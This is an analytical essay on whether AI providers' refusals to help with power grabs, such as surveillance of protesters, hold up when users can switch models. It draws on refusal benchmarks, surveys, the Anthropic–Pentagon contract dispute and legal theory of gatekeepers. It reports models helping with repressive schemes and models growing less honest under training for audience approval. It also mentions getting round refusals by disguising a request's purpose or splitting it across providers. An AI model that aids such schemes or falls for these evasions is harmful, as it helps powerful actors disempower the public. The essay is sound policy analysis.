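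GPT-5.4 refused to build a system that would use facial recognition to identify protest organisers. DeepSeek agreed to design a "Civic Responsibility Score" that rewarded citizens for sharing government content and punished them for joining unauthorised protests. All five models refused requests much less often when the purpose was disguised, so some refused users may not need another provider at all. Other AI models graded the answers, and Hall had not yet checked their grades against human ones.

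In September 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues put 58 requests adapted from Hall's directly to eight commercial models (*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*). The subjects included election manipulation, military coups and ethnic persecution. They compared the results with those for 58 non-political requests of similar severity, on subjects such as cybercrime and harassment.

| Model | Refused political requests | Refused non-political requests |
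|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 96.6% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 87.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 79.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.7% | 84.2% |

Seven of the eight models refused most of the political requests, but Gemini 3.5 Flash helped at least partly with 46 of the 58. The models agreed much more closely on the non-political requests. Models from competing developers in two countries refuse almost uniformly on some subjects, which suggests that their disagreement over political requests is not technically necessary.

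The two tests seem to contradict each other about DeepSeek, which helped with nearly 80% of Hall's direct requests but refused nearly 80% of those in the later study. The requests were not identical, the scoring differed, and the developer may have changed the model in between. Grok's results also varied. Grok 4 helped with half of Hall's requests, while Grok 4.3 was the strictest model in PowerBench. A user looking for a lenient model therefore can't rely on reputation, but can try several models with little effort.

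### How often would every provider refuse?

Suppose that five models each independently refuse 41.3% of requests for help with power grabs against a society. The chance that all five refuse a given request is 0.413 to the fifth power, or about 1.2%, so a user who tries all five gets help with almost 99% of requests. The arithmetic is similar for a bond issuer who publishes the best of several ratings, except that the user needs only one model to agree.

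Real models probably don't refuse independently of one another, because some requests are more likely than others to be refused by any model. If each of the 24 models in PowerBench had independently refused 41.3% of requests, about ten would have refused a typical request, and fewer than one request in a thousand would have been refused by 18 or more. Yet 18 refused the request from the records commission's chair. This is only one example, selected for publication, but it suggests that refusals cluster on the same requests.

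Clustering makes a large difference. Suppose instead that 30% of the requests are blatant and each model refuses 90% of those, while it refuses only 20.4% of the rest. The average refusal rate is still 41.3%, but all five models now refuse far more often:

| Models tried | All refuse, independent decisions | All refuse, some requests blatant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| 2 | 17.1% | 27.2% |
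| 3 | 7.0% | 22.5% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 17.7% |

In the second case, a user with a blatant request gets no help from any provider 59% of the time, while a user with a subtler request almost always finds one that will help.

However closely the models agree, the share of requests that all of them refuse cannot exceed the most lenient model's refusal rate. In PowerBench, the most lenient model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, refused five of the 192 requests for help with power grabs (2.6%), so at least 187 got some help from at least one model.

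The same calculation for the eight models that Liu and colleagues tested shows that one lenient model can greatly reduce unanimous refusals of political requests. Without Gemini 3.5 Flash, the remaining seven would unanimously refuse about 29% of these requests if they decided independently, and at most 60% if their refusals overlapped as much as possible. Including Gemini lowers these figures to 6% and 21%. On the same assumptions, all eight would unanimously refuse between 78% and 84% of the non-political requests.

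Making an already strict model stricter therefore does little to stop a user who is willing to try every model. The rating agencies that refused to accept liability in 2010 succeeded because all the large ones refused. To stop such a user, every AI provider whose model is good enough for the task would likewise have to refuse.

### Do refused users look elsewhere?

Four in five US adults who use AI assistants have tried more than one, according to a June 2026 survey of 1,999 users in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026). About 43% regularly used different assistants for different tasks. In the previous month, 86% had used ChatGPT, 77% Gemini, 34% Claude, 20% Grok and 10% DeepSeek.

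A company normally has one auditor at a time, so it has to dismiss one firm to get a clean opinion from another. An AI user can keep a favourite assistant for everyday work and take only the refused request to a rival, so the first provider loses one conversation but may keep the customer. This could weaken the pressure on providers to cater to users, but it also means that counting lost customers would miss most cases of users taking refused requests elsewhere. Zou, who works for a company called Profound, notes that saved conversations, preferences and files make it hard to change assistants permanently. These matter much less to someone who needs help with a single request.

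In a late 2025 survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), 82% of 170 active users had used at least two assistants in the previous six months, and 53% at least three. Users also rated nine possible reasons for adopting an assistant. Grok's users rated its policy on censorship and content highest, at 3.69 out of 5, and no other assistant's users rated content policy as highly.

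Of the 170 people who answered a question about the most frustrating limitation of AI models, 15% mentioned censorship, such as refusals of harmless requests or blocks on creative writing. Only invented facts came up more often. Most of the complaints about censorship were about ChatGPT and Claude, and five of the six people who had switched to Grok as their main assistant came from ChatGPT.

This fits the idea that strict providers lose users to permissive ones, but the evidence is thin. Only 26 people rated Grok, and the researchers recruited mainly through online technology forums, so the sample leans towards enthusiasts. The survey also doesn't show what the Grok users wanted to ask, since someone who wants cruder jokes and someone who wants a list of dissidents could both give content policy as their reason.

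### How people judge a refusal

On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing AI models, users type a request, see two models' answers side by side and vote for the better one. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used a trained classifier to find the refusals in nearly 50,000 of these comparisons and to separate those made on ethical grounds from those made on technical grounds, such as a lack of access to current data.

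Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, which is below half because users can also declare a tie. Technical refusals, in which the model says it can't help, won 16%. Ethical refusals, in which it says it won't, won 8%, and 4% when the other response was an ordinary answer. Users apparently mind ethical refusals more than technical ones.

Users judged refusals less harshly when the request was highly sensitive, for example because it involved illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also found that the form of a refusal matters. In that study, 480 participants evaluated 3,840 request-response pairs. A response that gave general information but no usable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The user's actual motive made almost no difference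 to their reaction.

A provider might therefore keep more customers by refusing politely and offering some general information. That would probably satisfy a curious student, but an interior ministry official who needs working software to track protesters would still have just as much reason to try another provider.

The votes are also a poor measure of how often users switch to another model after a refusal. A Chatbot Arena user who votes against a refusal already has the other model's answer on the screen, so the vote doesn't show whether a person who received only the refusal would have looked for another model, reworded the request or given up.

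### What refusals do to market shares

In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) estimated how refusals affect competition. They used votes from the same website, later renamed LMArena, to model whether users make risky requests and which AI system they prefer given that it might refuse.

They found that proprietary models gave better answers and held larger market shares, but refused more often than open-source ones. Those refusals gave the weaker open-source models a chance to compete for risky requests. Suppose a user values a proprietary model's answer at 10 and an open-source model's at 7. If the proprietary model refuses half of all risky requests, its average value for those requests is 5, so the user does better with the open-source model. The proprietary model is still the better choice for safe requests.

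If every provider had to apply the same policy, the open-source models would lose this advantage. Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that such a rule could further concentrate the market among proprietary providers. A regulator considering the rule as a way to stop users from shopping for a permissive model would therefore have to weigh its benefits against the possible harm to competition.

The result also suggests why a strict provider might be tempted to cater to users, since being strict loses it part of the market to competitors with worse products. But the market shares come from an economic model based on votes at a test site, where nobody pays or signs a contract. The study's category of risky requests also covers much more than disempowering ones.

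None of these surveys or votes recorded users switching providers after being refused a disempowering request. Getting better evidence would require following particular users from one provider to the next. A provider can see that it refused someone and that the person stopped asking, but it usually can't see what they did on a competitor's service.

### When moving on is reasonable

A user who goes elsewhere after a refusal may be right. Hall sets out the argument that a request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could come from an ordinary public office or a censor, and the model often lacks the context to tell which. On this view, elected governments and courts should decide what officials may do, and a private company should not overrule them. The opposing argument is that models do more and more work for people, so without the right values they will become tools for abuse.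 Hall thinks both sides are partly right.

Some refusals even protect the powerful. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues wrote requests from ordinary citizens for help with lawful, peaceful politics, such as organising a petition or writing an opinion piece. Four Chinese companies' models refused 86% of the requests about China and 24% of identical requests about a foreign democracy. They often refused even when the citizen supported the government. The four US models refused 23% of the requests about China.

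A Chinese citizen who turns to a US model for help with a petition is also shopping for a more permissive provider. If all providers adopted the strictest policy on political requests, none would help this citizen. So whether easy switching is good or bad depends on which refusals it lets people get around.

### Open-weight models as the last resort

A user refused by every provider can still use an open-weight model, and some are lenient even without modification. Google's Gemma 4 31B refused 6.2% of requests for help with power grabs in PowerBench, the second-lowest rate of the 24 models tested.

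Liu and colleagues distinguish between restrictions a developer builds into its service and those it trains into the model's parameters. Restrictions in the service, such as a filter that checks each request, apply only to people who use that service. Restrictions in the parameters are included in every copy of the model, but anyone who holds a copy can retrain it to refuse less. The developer can't suspend that user's account, see the requests or take the model back.

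The main obstacles are quality and effort. Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that open-source models are lower in quality than proprietary ones. In Awan and colleagues' survey of seven assistants, users of Meta's Llama, an open-weight model, were the least satisfied, rating it 2.95 out of 5. The researchers attributed its low ratings mainly to the difficulty of setting up and using such models. Only 21 people rated Llama, and newer open-weight models may well be better and easier to run.

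Margaret Roberts (2018), cited by Liu and colleagues, found that Chinese censorship deters many users by making information harder to get, even if determined users can still reach it. A refusal may similarly deter someone with a passing idea and no technical skills.

Refusal will probably work less well against the users who could do the most harm. An individual who gives up after one refusal was unlikely to take power from a whole society anyway. A security ministry can hire engineers, buy computers and adapt an open-weight model. It may still lose time if it has built its systems around one provider, a problem the Pentagon faced in its dispute with Anthropic.

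## What happened when the Pentagon was refused by Anthropic?

On February 26, 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day, but more than six months later it was still moving classified work off Claude. This is the best-documented case of a powerful customer changing AI providers after a refusal, because the dispute produced company statements, released contracts and two court rulings.

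Anthropic, not its model, refused the Pentagon by turning down a contract term, whereas PowerBench and similar tests measure how a model answers a single request.

### Two limits in a military contract

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

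US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. The fullest account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's rules for military customers were looser than its rules for the public, and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But they prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Lethal autonomous warfare means the use of weapons that select and attack targets without a human. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

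In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. Its concessions look a little like catering to a client, although rules written for the public may not suit an intelligence agency. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

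Refusals by the model itself had caused much less trouble. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

### The break

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24. By the court's account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it didn't, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

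Amodei (2026) replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. He refused to give way, but accepted that the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) could choose another contractor, and offered to help it switch without disrupting military operations.

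On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal decision followed on March 3, and days later the Pentagon ordered its units to remove Claude within 180 days.

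The two sides were still negotiating. On March 4, the day after the formal decision, Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei a message about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The Pentagon argues that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the military operates. Common Dreams quotes its spokesman Sean Parnell calling the demand a "simple, commonsense request" and saying that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions. Voters choose the president, and Congress and the courts limit what the president can do, whereas Anthropic is unelected. If every supplier could add its own prohibitions, the military's options would depend on whose software it used.

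The limits also raised a practical worry. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of them. An officer responding to an attack could hardly wait for that call. Anthropic meant the offer to make the limits more flexible, but it would also have given the company a say in particular operations.

Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract limited only by current law might allow this. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's models are too unreliable and would put soldiers and civilians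 at risk. He thought such weapons might eventually be necessary, and said the department had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

It is therefore debatable whether Anthropic refused a disempowering request. The limit on weapons had more to do with safety than with anyone losing power. The surveillance limit is the stronger case, because a government with a file on every citizen could easily pick out its opponents. But the California court's account describes no surveillance task that Anthropic had blocked, and the company said its limits had not affected any government mission. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning it. The Pentagon was asking for permission in advance. Anthropic could reasonably object even if current officials had no such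 plans, since later officials could use the same permission.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, but talks had begun earlier. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicating that OpenAI agreed that day to expand its 2025 contract.

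The new agreement allows "all lawful purposes", in nearly the same words that Anthropic had rejected. But OpenAI says it has the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The companies' terms differ mainly in how they set and enforce the limits:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
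| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires a human |
| Technical control | None over models in use on Pentagon systems | Models run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safety filters |

OpenAI's limit on weapons looks weaker as written, because the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limit. It also says fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud service does not allow.

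OpenAI added the clause on purchased data on March 2, after announcing the deal. The clause covers Amodei's main example but applies only to deliberate surveillance, which leaves room for argument about what the government intended.

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Amodei told his staff that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater", according to a leaked memo that the California court quotes. Each company had an interest in making its own terms look stronger. The Pentagon got the wording it wanted, but it may not have found a more permissive provider in practice.

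The Pentagon also tried to get a more permissive model. Through a freedom of information lawsuit, Biddle obtained a contract document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version of its model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft, that it rejected the clause, and that the final contract omits it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. If OpenAI is right, the Pentagon's new provider also refused one of its demands but kept the work.

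Less is known about the other two companies, xAI and Google. By September 8 the government had not released their contracts for work on classified networks. Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" language in those contracts, but it does not show whether the companies negotiated their own limits. Hegseth had said that other vendors never raised Anthropic's concerns, while OpenAI said that several leading developers generally shared its limits.

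### How long the switch took

On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on the Maven Smart System, military software from Palantir, had moved months earlier. Michael expected to finish by the end of September. His September 10 update came 195 days after Hegseth announced the break and more than a week after the Pentagon's own 180-day deadline.

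The Pentagon could not switch models as quickly as an ordinary user can, because other contractors had built Claude into their products and the Pentagon tests each new model for security before approving it. It still had AI in the meantime, because Hegseth had required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months and Amodei had offered to do so for as long as necessary. The delay might have hurt the Pentagon much more if Anthropic had withdrawn its models at once.

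Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never have relied on a single model, even without a dispute, because any one developer might fall behind. "So the number one idea is to get multiple models", he said. With several models already installed, the Pentagon could respond much faster if another provider refused, and that provider would have less bargaining power.

Any loss of quality is harder to judge. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. But Michael had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and had reason to present the change as a success. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to tools those systems lacked, such as the ability to build AI agents, so this is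 not good evidence that the replacement models were worse.

The government did not entirely stop using Anthropic's models. In April, Anthropic offered its new model Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying it. A customer that leaves a provider over one refusal may still come back for a product it cannot get elsewhere.

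### A penalty beyond the lost contract

Hegseth's announcement tried to bar the Pentagon's contractors from doing business with Anthropic, whereas a company that dismisses its auditor does not usually forbid its suppliers to hire the same firm. Anthropic immediately objected, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), that he had no authority to restrict contractors' other business. The government later conceded in court that no law supported that part of the order.

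Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. Anthropic made these estimates for a lawsuit, and a court order in March suspended many of the penalties, so the estimates don't measure its actual losses. Early signs of harm included one partner switching to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration and more than a hundred business customers contacting Anthropic with concerns. By comparison, audit offices lose few clients by giving adverse opinions.

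The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, which led to two cases. In the first, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and raised no supply chain concerns. Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was using it. But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI vendor it wanted.

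The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which declined in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against the danger of managing military procurement during an active conflict.

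On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, under a broader law from 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive. Anthropic could not change a model already in use, but the Pentagon would need updates, and Anthropic could train its restrictions into the next version. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

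The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a company openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

The two rulings differ on why Anthropic was penalized. Lin concluded that Anthropic's public criticism led to the penalties. If so, a company that refused quietly might lose only the contract. The appeals court found that Anthropic lost its place because it rejected a term the Pentagon considered essential. On that view, refusal alone can lead to penalties, and a provider has to weigh far more than one customer's fees.

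On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still pending in November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

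OpenAI took on the work but told the government not to penalize Anthropic by designating it a supply chain risk. It also asked the government to make OpenAI's terms available to every developer. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. None of this stopped the Pentagon from replacing Claude, because it could use the new suppliers' models without their approval of how it had treated Anthropic.

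### Customers who moved to Claude

Some consumers moved to Anthropic after the dispute. *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?* (Andrews, 2026) reports that Claude overtook ChatGPT to top Apple's US ranking of free apps. Anthropic reported record daily sign-ups. Its number of free users had grown by more than 60% since January, and its paid subscribers had more than doubled in 2026.

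Many people who switched gave political or ethical reasons. They left a provider because it had agreed to work with the Pentagon, which is the opposite of leaving one because it refused a request. Switching was also fairly easy, since users could take their chat histories and prompts with them.

But the growth figures start in January, before the break, so the dispute cannot explain all of the increase. Some people may have tried Claude because it was in the news, and the figures don't show how many of them stayed. They also don't show how much the new subscribers paid, so we can't tell whether that revenue made up for the government business Anthropic lost or stood to lose.

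Anthropic could win these customers because its refusal was public, unlike a model's refusal in a private conversation.

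## Where does the comparison between professionals and AI providers hold, and where does it fail?

The Pentagon took more than six months to replace one AI model, while someone refused once can try another model in seconds. Legal theory suggests that this difference matters a great deal. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish private parties who could have disrupted misconduct by refusing to cooperate. In a later summary, Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, wrote that when misconduct is intentional, gatekeeping depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can "contract around honest gatekeepers". Opinion shopping is one way to do this.

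### When can a gatekeeper hold out?

Gilson (1990), in *The Devolution of the Legal Profession*, worked out what a gatekeeper needs for a refusal to stick. The example was strategic litigation, in which a company sues mainly to impose costs on someone else. An employer might sue former staff who have started a competing business, for instance, just to frighten off their investors. Lawyers can prevent such lawsuits if four conditions hold:

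- The client needs the lawyer's service to carry out the plan.
- The lawyer can tell fairly reliably when a client means to misuse the service.
- The lawyer is willing to give up the fee.
- The client can't easily take the work to another lawyer.

Gilson thought American business lawyers had once met all four, mainly because clients found it hard to judge legal work. A good lawyer can lose a case, and a protective clause in a contract may never come into play. Companies therefore stayed with a firm whose record they knew, and the firm came to know their business. If they left, they had to teach a new firm their business and take a chance on the quality of its work. A client would accept a refusal unless getting its way was worth that trouble and risk. In a 1959 survey of 286 manufacturers, three quarters kept outside lawyers on a continuing basis.

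Companies then began to hire experienced lawyers as in-house general counsel, who could judge outside lawyers' work and choose a different specialist for each job. Gilson cites a Harvard study of 13 large legal departments. Some of these companies had once given a single firm more than 30% of their spending on outside lawyers, but by 1983 none gave any firm more than 20%. A law firm that refused a client's request could now lose the work much more easily.

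Gilson called this account "at best a stylized history" and had no data showing that lawyers had ever turned away many strategic lawsuits. The account is more useful as an explanation of what gives a professional the power to refuse than as evidence that refusals used to work.

### Do AI providers meet these conditions?

AI providers rarely control something a principal can't do without. The interior ministry official who wants software to track protest organisers could hire programmers, although they would take longer, and one of them might refuse or talk to a journalist. AI is closer to indispensable when a task needs more labour than any staff could supply, such as reading every citizen's messages.

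Even then, the official needs only one willing provider. *Multiple Gatekeepers* points out that most business transactions involve several gatekeepers. A company selling shares, for example, may need an auditor, a lawyer and an underwriter, the bank that handles the sale. Suppose each gatekeeper and each AI provider independently refuses 40% of improper requests. A company that asks one gatekeeper of each kind and needs all three to agree fails 78% of the time, while a user who needs help from any one of three AI providers fails only 6% of the time.

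AI models are also often less able than professionals to detect misuse. Gilson argued that lawyers have to learn the facts in such detail before drafting a complaint that they can usually see why the client wants to sue. A model may receive only one request, and all five models in Hall's test refused much less often when the purpose was disguised. A principal could also split a program into harmless-looking parts and ask a different provider for each. This disadvantage may shrink as AI agents spend longer working through an organisation's files, since they could learn as much about its plans as a lawyer would.

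Anthropic has shown that some AI providers are willing to lose money by refusing. Gilson attributed lawyers' willingness to do the same partly to the kind of people who choose the profession and partly to what law schools teach them. Unlike a lawyer, an AI model earns no fee, but its refusals can lose money for the company that trains it, and that company can retrain it to refuse less.

AI providers' greatest weakness is how easily users can switch. Users can judge much of the work themselves, for example by running a program, and they can put the same question to two models. Large organisations find it harder to switch, but the Pentagon's decision to use several models resembles what general counsel did to law firms.

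Gilson also cites a study of Chicago lawyers in which the most prestigious had the least control over their clients, likely because they worked for large companies with expert lawyers of their own. Similarly, AI providers probably have the least power over governments and companies that employ their own engineers, which are also the customers best able to take power from others.

### Which differences make defection easier?

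Most of the differences between AI providers and the professions make it easier for a principal to get around a refusal:

| | Auditors, rating agencies and lawyers | AI providers | Effect on defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a refusal withholds | Often a signature that others trust | Mostly labour | Easier |
| Whether outsiders see the switch | Usually for auditors, rarely for lawyers | Almost never | Easier |
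| Licensing | Authorities can bar a lenient professional | No comparable professional licence | Easier |
| Number of sellers | Three large rating agencies, four large audit firms, very many lawyers | Many models, but fewer that can do the hardest tasks | Easier than for ratings, harder than for legal advice |
| Cost and speed of switching | High for a whole audit, lower for a single legal opinion | Seconds for one request, months for a built-in system | Much easier for individuals, somewhat easier for institutions |
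| Reach of one policy | Partners and offices of one firm differ | One policy can cover millions of conversations | Harder within one provider |
| Copying | Clients can't copy a professional's judgement | Anyone can copy and alter an open-weight model | Easier |

Professionals can be only so lenient, because their clients need a signature that others trust. *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers* argues that certifiers, who vouch for a product's quality to its buyers, often have good commercial reasons to be accurate, although markets can fail. If buyers learn that a certifier approves everything, its approval becomes worthless. A lenient AI provider that sells only labour does not face this limit, because its customers are not buying a signature.

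A professional's approval can also protect the client. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) criticises enforcers for being lenient with corporate wrongdoers who relied on outside experts. A professional who refuses withholds that protection, but an AI provider's agreement to write a program usually wouldn't protect the user in this way.

AI users can switch providers privately, but they might keep switching even if they had to do it in public. Gilson expected the SEC's 1988 disclosure rules to end the threat of shopping for an accounting treatment, because a company would have to reveal what it wanted to hide. Yet Lennox found that companies were still shopping for audit opinions in the late 1990s.

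Licensing lets regulators punish lenient auditors, but it can also help opinion shoppers, because a small registered firm's opinion can satisfy the law as well as a large firm's. An AI user has no legal requirement to satisfy, so gains nothing from a provider's licence.

An AI provider applies a single policy to millions of conversations, which makes it harder for a user to find a more lenient judge within the same provider. Enron got Carl Bass taken off its audit, but an AI user can't ask the provider to assign someone more lenient. An audit partner may also depend on one client's fees, whereas a subscriber paying $20 a month can't negotiate an exception, though a customer as large as the Pentagon can at least try. But a single policy also repeats its mistakes across conversations, so a way of disguising a request that fools the model once may work for everyone who hears about it.

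Copying also makes leniency harder to reverse. Jenkens & Gilchrist could not sell any more tax opinions after it closed, but if the developer of an open-weight model closed, people could keep using and altering their copies.

### What the comparison predicts

If the comparison is sound, a determined principal should be able to get whatever help the most lenient capable provider will give. Tests such as PowerBench, where nearly every request for help with a power grab got some help from at least one model, strongly support this. It is much less certain that ordinary users will keep trying until they find that model.

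The provider's model also has to be capable of the task. Suppose three models refuse 5%, 30% and 50% of disempowering requests. All three can draft a speech, but only the two stricter ones can build a national surveillance system. At most 5% of requests for speeches will be refused by all three models. For the surveillance system, up to 30% of requests can be refused by both capable models, and the most lenient model can't fulfill them. A strict provider therefore blocks the most requests when its model is well ahead of the others, and fewer as they catch up.

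Ambiguous requests should produce the most successful shopping. In the earlier invented example, 30% of requests are blatant and the rest are ambiguous, and each model refuses 90% of the blatant ones and 20.4% of the ambiguous ones. Out of 1,000 requests, the first model refuses 270 blatant ones and about 143 ambiguous ones. If every refused user tries one more model, the second model helps with 27 of the blatant requests and about 114 of the ambiguous ones. Users with blatant requests would then try a second model more often but succeed much less often.

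The evidence for this is moderate. Issuers shopped more for ratings of complex bonds, and AI models differ more in how they handle political requests than in how they handle requests involving cybercrime and harassment. But no study described here records which refused requests users take elsewhere.

Strict providers should also lose some customers they have never refused. The evidence for this is fairly good in auditing, where offices that issued adverse opinions attracted slightly fewer new clients, but weak for AI. A few survey respondents moved from ChatGPT to Grok, whose users cared about its content policy, but many people moved to Claude after Anthropic refused the Pentagon. Companies can read about adverse audit opinions in public filings, while most AI refusals are private, so an AI provider's reputation for strictness may depend on a few publicised cases.

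Finally, simple before-and-after comparisons should miss much of the effect. Suppose that a provider receives 1,000 disempowering requests a month, tightens its policy, and then receives 600. Its records can't show whether the other 400 requests were deterred or went to a competitor, so it may overestimate how many it deterred. This prediction is well supported, because early studies of auditor changes went wrong for a similar reason.

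### Will competition make providers more lenient?

Rating agencies adjusted their results to win business, which suggests that AI providers might loosen their rules over time. The evidence for this is mixed.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training AI models to win over an audience makes them behave worse. They had two small open-weight models, one Qwen and one Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote competing versions for each product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people, played by another AI model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on its winning versions. In a variant, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

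Another AI model checked the results for five problems, such as false claims about a product. The problems became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, even though the researchers had instructed the models to be truthful. With the variant method, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The one exception was Llama's share, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Some of the increases were small, such as the rise in the share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading, from 2.3% to 2.6%.

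Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, in 56% of 925 comparisons. So competing for approval can make a model less honest without anyone intending it. The experiment did not test refusals, so it is only indirect evidence about them. But Chatbot Arena's users rarely voted for ethical refusals, so a model trained on their votes would probably learn to refuse less, even if its developers didn't intend that.

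Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, is more optimistic about competition. In this mathematical model, one AI provider serves several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use its model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the agency suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training. Each agency wants its chatbot to have a total amount of training equal to

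(β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1 + β))

where b is the cost to the agency of an undertrained chatbot's mistakes, A is how strongly its profit depends on its costs, λ is the price of training, and β is how quickly training reduces mistakes. The agency pays only for what the provider has not already supplied.

Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with lower costs takes business from its rivals. But more competitors can reduce investment, because each earns less. The provider may invest too little because the agencies keep part of the benefit.

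The result probably doesn't extend to disempowering requests. The main analysis excludes catastrophic risks and has only one provider, so customers can't switch. It also assumes that unsafe behaviour hurts the company using the model. If β is 1, the amount of training an agency wants is proportional to the square root of b, the loss it suffers from mistakes, so cutting that loss to a quarter halves the training it wants. If the agency loses nothing from mistakes, it pays for no training. When a ministry uses AI to track protesters, the protesters suffer the harm, and the ministry would rather have a model that refuses less.

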